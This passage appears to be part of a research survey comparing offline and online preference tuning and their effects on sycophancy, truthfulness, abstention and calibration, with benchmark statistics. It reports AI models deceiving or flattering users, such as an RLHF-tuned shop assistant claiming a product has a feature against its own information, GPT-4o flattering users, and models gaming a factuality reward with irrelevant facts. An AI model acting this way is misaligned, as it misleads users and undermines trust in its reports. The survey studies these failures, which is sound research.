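Older studies disagree about whether sycophancy starts in pretraining. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report that pretrained models generally follow misleading cues much less than tuned ones. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours, and measured both in 13 checkpoints of open models.

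One way a model can agree with users is by deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Another way is to drop an answer when the user objects. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every tuned model dropped its answer more often than its pretrained version did, even when the two had been equally confident in the answer.

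Comparing models at equal certainty matters because the sharpening described in the previous section can hide sycophancy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%. The right answer leads by log 3, or about 1.1, so a user's suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the wrong answer will make it the more likely one. If tuning changes the probabilities to 95% and 1%, the lead grows to about 4.6, and the same suggestion no longer changes the model's answer, even though it shifts the log-odds just as much.

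DPO's effect also varied here. The Tülu 3 models gave way to users most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave way more after each stage. None of these studies compares DPO with PPO from the same starting model or measures sycophancy after each round of iterative DPO, so they can't show whether training on answers newly sampled from the model makes sycophancy worse.

### When claims stop following the facts

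Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, study something broader than sycophancy. They take their definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability $p$ that a model privately assigns to a statement, read from its answer to a multiple-choice question, with its explicit claim $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false):

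$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it also asserts the third, the index rises to 0.35. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The correlation, and therefore the index, is undefined for a model that says yes to everything.

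The main experiment simulated a shop where a user wants a certain feature and the assistant has information about the cheapest product. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
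| Nothing either way | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The middle row is rare direct evidence about how often a model admits ignorance. Before tuning, the assistant usually conveyed that it didn't know, and afterwards it hardly ever did. A measure of how closely its claims followed its information (Cramér's V, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Its answers to the multiple-choice questions changed less, so it seems to have kept much of the information but stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues conclude that tuning made the model more indifferent to truth. But they compare one model before and after tuning, in a setting where an encouraging falsehood pleases the customer, so the result is better evidence about the effect of the reward than about the effect of online sampling.

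They also counted rhetorical tricks such as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Those counts are less reliable because human raters agreed with one another only a little more than expected by chance.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

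In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in trials liked it and OpenAI released the update.

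A reward signal of this kind is usually used for reinforcement learning on fresh answers, so the tuning was probably online. But OpenAI's explanation is about the reward, and user ratings may be an especially risky reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas hired labelers usually judge answers to other people's prompts. The conjecture is untested, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary preference tuning would make a model as sycophantic.

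### Is it deception?

"Mislead" and "deceive" suggest a speaker who knows the truth and hides it. The reading experiment doesn't show that, because the code had often cut off the text the model needed to answer correctly. Its invented quotations therefore look more like bluffing than lying. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended, meaning that the developers didn't intend it. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. That model may have had no internal signal that its program was wrong, or the method may have looked for the wrong signal.

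The shop experiment makes a stronger case, since the assistant contradicted information it had. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu object to such language because AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that a system can have "effective" beliefs and intentions, meaning how it represents the world and which outcomes it favours. Their results don't depend on who is right, because a customer who buys the wrong product is misled either way, and the gap between the assistant's information and its claims can be measured.

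Changing an answer when a user disagrees is not always sycophantic, because the disagreement is some evidence of a mistake. But a reasonable speaker would change an answer less often when surer of it. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative answer, OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 chat models abandoned their most certain answers almost as often as their least certain ones, which looks like compliance. Qwen2.5's chat version behaved more reasonably, giving up nearly all of its least certain answers and about a quarter of its most certain ones. Simply training models never to change their answers wouldn't fix the problem, because they would also keep wrong answers when the user is right.

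## What changes when the reward measures truth instead of helpfulness?

A reward that checks facts can make a model much more honest, and two studies suggest that online tuning with such a reward works at least as well as offline tuning. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an online method to cut a model's share of false answers from 54% to 19%. When the reward treated "I don't know" as an error, the same method left the share at 48%. Training a model on its own fresh answers therefore doesn't by itself make it less honest, and much of the benefit depends on what the reward counts as a mistake.

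### Telling "I don't know" apart from a wrong answer

Wei and colleagues trained two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with up to 50 web pages per question. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They used GRPO with three possible rewards:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if the model abstains}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is false}\end{cases}$$

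They compared this with a binary reward, which gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to everything else.

Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, and one abstains while the other is false. Under the binary reward both score −1. The group's average is also −1, so both have an advantage of zero and training has no reason to prefer either. With three rewards the scores are 0 and −1 and the average is −0.5. The abstention then has an advantage of +0.5 and the false answer −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. (Wei and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into +1 and −1.)

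Training discourages abstention on questions the model often gets right. If a group has two correct answers, one abstention and one false answer, the average reward is 0.25, so the abstention's advantage is −0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The three rewards match the SimpleQA scoring rule described earlier with $k=1$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the binary reward, any chance of being right is enough.

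### Offline, iterative and online tuning with truth labels

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. For some rows, the share of correct answers is calculated by adding the false share to the study's "truthfulness" score, which is the correct share minus the false share.

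| Tuning | Correct | Abstained | False | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% | 41% |
| Offline DPO | 41.0% | 7.9% | 51.1% | 45% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 7.0% | 48.7% | 48% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 8.7% | 45.7% | 50% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 24.0% | 31.7% | 58% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 16.4% | 42.8% | 49% |
| Online GRPO, three rewards | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 70% |
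| Online GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% | 52% |
| Online GRPO, binary reward with knowledge labels | 50.0% | 11.7% | 38.3% | 57% |
| RLHF baseline | 42.9% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 46% |

Offline DPO reduced false answers by only three points, iterative DPO by more, and online GRPO with a three-level reward by 35. GRPO gave the same share of correct answers as the third round of iterative DPO but abstained on 13 more questions per hundred, which accounted for nearly all of its advantage. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest falsely. GRPO with a binary reward answered nearly all of them falsely.

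Iterative DPO lost much of its earlier gain in round four. False answers became more common on all four question sets. The largest increase, from 33.7% to 52.7%, was on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated offline tuning can't balance trying new answers against exploiting known ones, but they didn't test this. Over-training is another possible explanation, since iterative DPO also peaked and then declined in Wu and colleagues' chat experiments. The round-four result comes from a single run, and stopping a round earlier would have given 32% false answers instead of 43%.

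The gap between DPO and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of online sampling, because the algorithm also differed and DPO's learning rate was three times as high. The two methods also had different instructions about when to abstain, which may matter more.

To build the DPO pairs, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. The pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown questions, and a correct answer above a wrong one for the rest. A question that the model answers correctly only 1% of the time would therefore have a 92% chance of being labelled known. GRPO with three rewards favours abstaining whenever the model's chance of answering correctly is below 50%, so it would probably have led to more abstention than DPO even with the same sampling.

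One of the GRPO variants allows a closer comparison. It used the same 256-answer rule, giving +1 for abstaining on questions beyond the model's knowledge and −1 for anything else, and it kept the binary reward for the remaining questions. This is the row "with knowledge labels". It gave 13 points fewer false answers than offline DPO and nine points more correct ones. But its truthfulness score of 11.7 was slightly below the 12.6 that iterative DPO reached in its third round. With similar labels, then, fresh answers seem to help, and the best round of iterative DPO did about as well as fully online GRPO. (Picking the best of four rounds flatters iterative DPO. On the other side, this GRPO variant penalised every abstention on a "known" question, while the DPO pairs contained no such penalty.)

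Adding the knowledge labels to the three-reward version didn't improve it. Wei and colleagues think this is because the labels describe what the model knew before training and go out of date as it learns. If so, online sampling has a particular advantage for teaching abstention, because whether "I don't know" is the best reply depends on what the model currently knows, and a fixed dataset doesn't update as that changes.

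### The same online method with other rewards

Replacing the binary reward with three rewards cut false answers from 47.7% to 18.8%, but also cut correct answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. Both runs used the same algorithm and fresh answers. The model trained with the binary reward still gave fewer false answers than the untuned model, because it learned to answer more questions correctly from the documents.

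Without documents, it did worse than no tuning. Llama's false answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% as its abstentions fell from about 15% to zero, and Qwen's false answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6%. With three rewards, false answers fell to 20.5% for Llama and 12.9% for Qwen. Correct answers also fell, from 22.7% before tuning to 18.6% for Qwen and by about one point for Llama.

The RLHF baseline can't serve as the missing test of a helpfulness reward, because Wei and colleagues don't name the reward model or its training data. They cite the InstructGPT work for the method, and their appendix gives only general settings for reinforcement learning. With documents, 49.6% of the baseline's answers were false. Without documents, false answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8% and correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%.

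Changing the reward for abstaining adjusts how cautious the model becomes. A reward of $a$ makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$, so the thresholds for −0.5, 0 and +0.5 are 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG the results moved as expected:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
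| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

A truth reward also needs a good checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the tuned model gave false answers to 3.6% of questions, correct answers to almost none, and abstained on the rest. It had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a model is useful. The model likely abstained so often because a rigid rule marks many correct answers as wrong for their wording, which makes abstention the safest reply.

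Training on factual questions didn't hurt math performance. On GSM8K, the three-reward Llama model solved 84.6% of problems, up from 83.0% before tuning, and gave wrong answers to 12.7%, down from 16.3%.

### Rewarding correct mathematics can discourage "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) show in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* how a correctness reward can reduce abstention even on subjects outside the training data. They trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earned 0, so a wrong guess scored no worse than abstaining.

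The models then received questions with no answer, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. All four models abstained less after training, on both mathematical and factual questions. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers whose starting point isn't given. The trained model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

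The remedy was to make 10% of the training problems unanswerable and award the point for "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini created them by editing ordinary problems, such as by deleting a necessary fact. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of unanswerable word problems and 1% of unanswerable factual questions. After training on the mixture, it abstained on 81% and 94%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved almost as much, but a 1.5-billion-parameter math model learned little until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

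GSM8K scores fell by at most five points, but scores on a competition test of only 40 problems fell by as many as ten. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable math problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The results on factual questions may not show that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, which is how Shi and colleagues interpret them. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. The tests of solvable problems don't rule out this behavior, because they were nearly all mathematics.

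Every run used online PPO, but changing a tenth of the problems reversed the effect for three of the four models. Online training reduced abstention here because the reward did not encourage abstaining.

### Long answers and a reward that models can game

A program or another model can quickly check answers to short questions. Long answers are harder to score, because a reward based on the share of true claims can favour answers that are accurate but unhelpful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and online tuning on long answers, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

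They measured truth with VeriScore, which works like FActScore but looks for support in web search results. Checking one answer originally took about two minutes, too slow for online training, so they built a parallel version that takes under five seconds. Both arms began with SFT on the model's own most accurate answers, which also taught it to reason before answering. The two arms then differed as follows:

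- In the offline arm, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and ran DPO on the pair with the largest gap in accuracy. The two answers had to be within about 10% of each other in length, so that DPO wouldn't simply learn to write less.
- In the online arm, GRPO sampled four new answers per prompt and scored them during training.

With $F$ as the number of supported claims and $T$ as the total, the online reward was

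$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's}\big]$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The extra 1 in the first denominator stops a very short answer from getting full marks: one true claim scores 0.5, while 20 true claims out of 20 score 0.95. The main model used accuracy and relevance, with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. These are averages over six sets of prompts, with GPT-4o judging the win rate:

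| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, accuracy and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Offline DPO and the main online model were almost equally accurate but differed widely in helpfulness. The online model won 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons with the starting model, and the offline model won 37.8%. However, the online reward included a term for relevance, while Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for accuracy alone.

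The accuracy-only GRPO run is a fairer comparison with DPO. It was 1.9 points more accurate than DPO, made about four more supported claims per answer and had a win rate 5.7 points higher. Online sampling may well have helped, but the other 10.9 points of the win-rate gap, about two thirds of the total, came from the relevance term in the reward.

The accuracy-and-detail row has the best factual scores and the lowest win rate, because the model had learned to raise its reward by adding correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version responded that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely fixed this, although a heavier weight on detail (λ = 0.1) brought the win rate back down to 45.7%.

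Goodhart's law applies to a truth reward too, although here the failure was that answers became irrelevant rather than false. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to about 10 in the accuracy-only run and 11 in the main one. No people checked these results, and the final test used the original version of VeriScore, the same tool that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect the tool's quirks.

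### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these rewards asks the model how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. This is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If that probability is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it claims certainty.

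The form of the penalty affects whether a model learns to answer correctly. With a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest confidence, an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average when the model reports 20% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy guessing task, a model trained this way learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right, while the Brier version got 34.4% right. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on real questions. Training a model on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers, also drove accuracy to zero.

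In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the key paragraphs so that the model often had too little information. The "other tasks" columns show averages across six question sets not used in training.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
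|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose so much. The model's stated confidence was still near 100% for almost every answer, as the AUROC of 0.50 suggests. On other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on the other tasks, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points.

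The third row gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the three-part *TruthRL* reward on a different scale, since doubling each number and subtracting 1 gives +1, 0 and −1. For this test, Damani and colleagues told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence instead. The gain in calibration was small, which makes sense because the model only learns from this reward whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

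The comparison favours the Brier version because it stated its confidence throughout training, while the correctness-only model did so for the first time in the test. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty first barely helped (ECE 0.34). A fairer control trained the correctness-only model further with the Brier penalty, but only on its analysis and confidence statements. This reduced the ECE to 0.08, so the model's average confidence was about right, but the AUROC was only 0.53, which means its individual confidence scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

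Similar runs with Olmo 2 and Qwen3 also improved calibration, though Qwen3's ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23. All of the training was online, so the overconfidence often seen after reinforcement learning isn't an unavoidable result of sampling fresh answers. The study didn't test whether offline pairs could do as well.

### Truth labels in offline tuning

Offline tuning also responds to truth labels, as FLAME's pairs ranked by factual accuracy already suggested. F-DPO, the method that Chaduvula and colleagues propose, makes two changes to ordinary DPO. One is the label swap described earlier, which ensures that a false answer never beats a true one. The other adds a margin to the loss:

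$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda\Delta\big)$$

Δ is 1 if the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 if both are true or both are false. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. Ordinary DPO gives a pair less weight once the model ranks it correctly. With this margin, the weight on a true-false pair falls to half its maximum only after the odds of the true answer against the false one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. In practice, training therefore keeps separating the two answers with nearly full weight.

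Of the 45,000 training pairs, 20,000 set a true answer against a false one. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to have noticeable factual errors:

| Starting model | Before tuning | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
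| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO led to fewer errors than ordinary DPO for all seven models, and fewer than the starting model for six. Helpfulness scores also rose. Five models were tested with each change separately, and for most of them the margin reduced errors more than the label swap did. For Qwen3-8B, the error rate was 28.0% with the swap alone and 15.0% with the margin alone. Gemma-2-9B was the exception, with ordinary DPO on swapped labels doing slightly better than the full method.

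Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% on the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option. Ordinary DPO lowered that score to 47.2%, while F-DPO raised it to 58.5%. Both runs were offline, so F-DPO's truth labels and margin explain why it raised the score when ordinary DPO lowered it.

The gains are probably smaller than the table suggests, since GPT-4o-mini was both labeller and judge. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts came from outside the training dataset, most of the starting models already made few errors, and F-DPO changed the error rate by no more than two points for any of them. Qwen3-8B improved most in the main test, but its error rate rose slightly on AlpacaEval, from 1.7% to 3.0%.

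## How much of the measured difference comes from something other than online sampling?

Factors other than online sampling may explain all of the measured difference in truthfulness, mathematics and code. Dong and colleagues' offline and iterative models differed by at most 1.4 points on every test of skill and knowledge, and chance could produce gaps that small. Other choices, such as the preference data or the program that marks the answers, have moved the same scores by 5 to 20 points. The gap in chat quality is too large to be due to chance, but it depends heavily on the reward model.

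### Is a gap of 1.4 points more than chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 2.4 points. A gap should be roughly twice that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Here is the same calculation for Dong and colleagues' two models:

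| Test | Questions | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 61.8% | 60.4% | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 79.8% | 80.7% | +0.9 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 64.5% | 65.3% | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 63.4% | 64.6% | +1.2 | 5.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 22.5% | 31.3% | +8.8 | 2.2 |

Only the chat result stands out. The TruthfulQA row uses one of the paper's two conflicting scores for the iterative model. With the other, 62.2%, the gap is +0.4, so the discrepancy between the paper's own tables is larger than either gap. (The usual multiple-choice score averages probabilities instead of counting right answers, which makes it slightly less noisy, with a standard error nearer 1.5 points. That doesn't change the conclusion.)

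This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired analysis accounts for this by using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If only the first model is right on $b$ of the $n$ questions and only the second is right on $c$, the gap between their scores is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

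A gap of 1.4 points on TruthfulQA is about 11 questions. If the models disagree on 163 questions, a fifth of the test, the standard error is 1.6 points and the gap is well within chance. If they disagree on only 41, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the gap becomes suggestive. The gap would exceed two standard errors only if they disagreed on about 30 questions or fewer. That seems unlikely for two models trained on different data, but the published totals don't show how many questions they disagreed on.

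Pairing also doesn't account for random variation between training runs. With one run per method, there is no way to know how much the scores would change if training were repeated.

### One model, several scores

Papers report at least four different GSM8K scores for the same model, Meta's public chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Dong and colleagues list 79.6%. Meng and colleagues list 68.7% in their main results and 78.5% in their later learning-rate experiment. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.7%. This 11-point range is larger than almost any effect of preference tuning on GSM8K in this literature.

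The same model's reported TruthfulQA scores also differ, with 43.9% in Dong and colleagues' table and 51.7% in Meng and colleagues'. Dong and colleagues probably entered the pretrained model's score in the chat model's row, which is a likelier explanation than the different test set-ups suggested in an earlier section. The pretrained Llama-3-8B, before any instruction tuning, scores 43.9%, a figure Yu and colleagues also found, while Liu and colleagues got 51.7% for the chat model. The error wouldn't affect Dong and colleagues' comparison of offline and iterative DPO, but correcting it would reduce their iterative model's lead over Meta's from 16.5 points to about 9.

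Retests of released models show more clearly how the test set-up can affect scores. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the usual benchmarks on several of the models that Meng and colleagues had trained. Liu and colleagues did the same with a later version of the SimPO model. The table shows changes in points from the starting model.

| Released model | TruthfulQA, Meng and colleagues | TruthfulQA, retest | GSM8K, Meng and colleagues | GSM8K, retest | Who retested |
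|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base, DPO | +8.2 | +8.2 | −7.7 | +5.0 | Pang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | +14.1 | +14.2 | −14.8 | +4.0 | Pang and colleagues |
| Mistral-Base, DPO | +12.7 | +10.3 | −6.4 | −8.0 | Pang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO | +12.2 | +12.2 | −13.0 | −5.0 | Liu and colleagues |

TruthfulQA results replicated almost perfectly for the Llama models, but GSM8K results didn't. Llama-3-Base's large losses in mathematics became gains. The last model lost 5.0 points in one test, 13.0 in another and 21.1 in Meng and colleagues' learning-rate experiment.

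All of Pang and colleagues' GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that they used only 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, too small to explain a 20-point disagreement about the SimPO model. A third team, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), also found gains in *LSC-DPO*. They did their own SFT on Llama-3-8B and then trained it on the same preference data. GSM8K rose from 49.2% to 55.0% with DPO and to 52.5% with SimPO. They also retested Meng and colleagues' released models and report very similar results.

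So the Llama-3-Base losses in the main benchmark table probably come more from the test than from the model. This also weakens the suggestion that heavy mathematics training during SFT protects a model from such losses, because one of the models that seemed to get worse may not have. Mistral-Base, however, did get worse at GSM8K in every test.

The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Meng et al. and Pang et al. both showed the model five worked examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain it. Test programs differ in whether they put the question in the model's chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the reply) and in how they find the final number in a solution. Preference tuning changes how a model lays out its answers, so a strict program could give a tuned model a lower score even if its arithmetic is as good as before.

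Sometimes the difference comes from the scoring rule alone. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the same Llama-3-Base starting model scores 81.4% in one paper and 61.3% in the other, probably because only the first corrected for the length of the endings.

The Mistral row has a different problem, which is that the tuned model was compared with different SFT models. Pang and colleagues used a public one that scored 42.9% on TruthfulQA, while the one in Meng and colleagues' table scored 40.4%. The tuned model scored practically the same in both tests, so the apparent gain from tuning was 2.4 points smaller in Pang and colleagues' comparison.

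### Chat scores depend on the judge

Dong and colleagues' iterative model beat the offline one on three chat tests, which makes a fluke less likely, but GPT-4 models judged the tests. They report that their iterative model scored 37.2% instead of 31.3% on AlpacaEval when the judge was configured differently.

Switching to a newer judge can reverse the ranking of two tuning methods. For Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues reported AlpacaEval win rates of 15.1% with DPO and 21.4% with SimPO. When Pang and colleagues retested the released models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO scored 5.1% and SimPO 4.3%.

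Results can differ even when the judge is the same. Two teams used GPT-4.1 to rate the released Llama-3-Base models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. In Pang and colleagues' test, the win rate was 3.9% for the SFT model and 20.4% for the DPO model. In Qu and colleagues' test, it was 26.4% for the SFT model and 16.3% for the DPO model, and all eight tuned models did worse than the SFT model. One team's pipeline may contain a bug, or the teams may have generated the answers differently. Until the cause is known, it is unclear whether preference tuning raises or lowers these models' scores on Arena-Hard, and any small difference between methods is also in doubt.

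### How far the preference data move the scores

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the method fixed and changed the data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same SFT, then ran offline DPO with the same training settings on each of five public datasets. They also built UltraMix, a dataset of pairs selected from all five.

| Preference data | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | HumanEval, Llama |
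|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 46.8% | 51.6% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| TuluDPO, a large general mixture | 56.8% | 54.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| ORPO mix, general with much mathematics | 52.3% | 53.5% | 82.0% | 77.3% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.3% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| HelpSteer, small and about helpfulness | 47.4% | 52.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% | 59.2% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs, code only | 56.2% | 52.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
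| UltraMix | 63.3% | 58.0% | 82.5% | 82.7% | 69.1% |

With Llama, the choice of dataset changed TruthfulQA scores by up to 16 points and HumanEval scores by up to 11.5, even though no model in the table learned from answers sampled during training. A study that compares offline DPO on one of these datasets with online tuning on other prompts could therefore find almost any gap, in either direction, depending on the dataset.

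These differences reflect the datasets' size as well as their content. With the same settings, a larger dataset means more updates, so HelpSteer's small size may explain why training on it had so little effect.

The starting model matters about as much. TuluDPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 9.9 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. UltraFeedback raised them by 3.4 points here and by 8.2 in Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base model, which had a different SFT stage and different training settings.

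Some of the apparent benefit of fresh answers could come from consistent labels, which offline data can have too. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels every pair, so its scores and the labels always agree. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair in five preference datasets with a separate reward model and found that in four of them it disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels. For their own dataset, UltraMix, they kept only pairs on which it agreed, and also selected for well-written prompts, high scores and a useful mix of tasks. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but Llama scored 6.5 points higher on TruthfulQA when tuned on it.

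Small changes in the data can also shift scores by as much as the gap between online and offline tuning. The last step in building UltraMix added 3,000 preference pairs to the existing 187,000, and both models' GSM8K scores rose by about 1.5 points. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the rise to the added examples. A rise of that size on one test could be due to chance, although each model's scores rose on 13 of the 14 tests.

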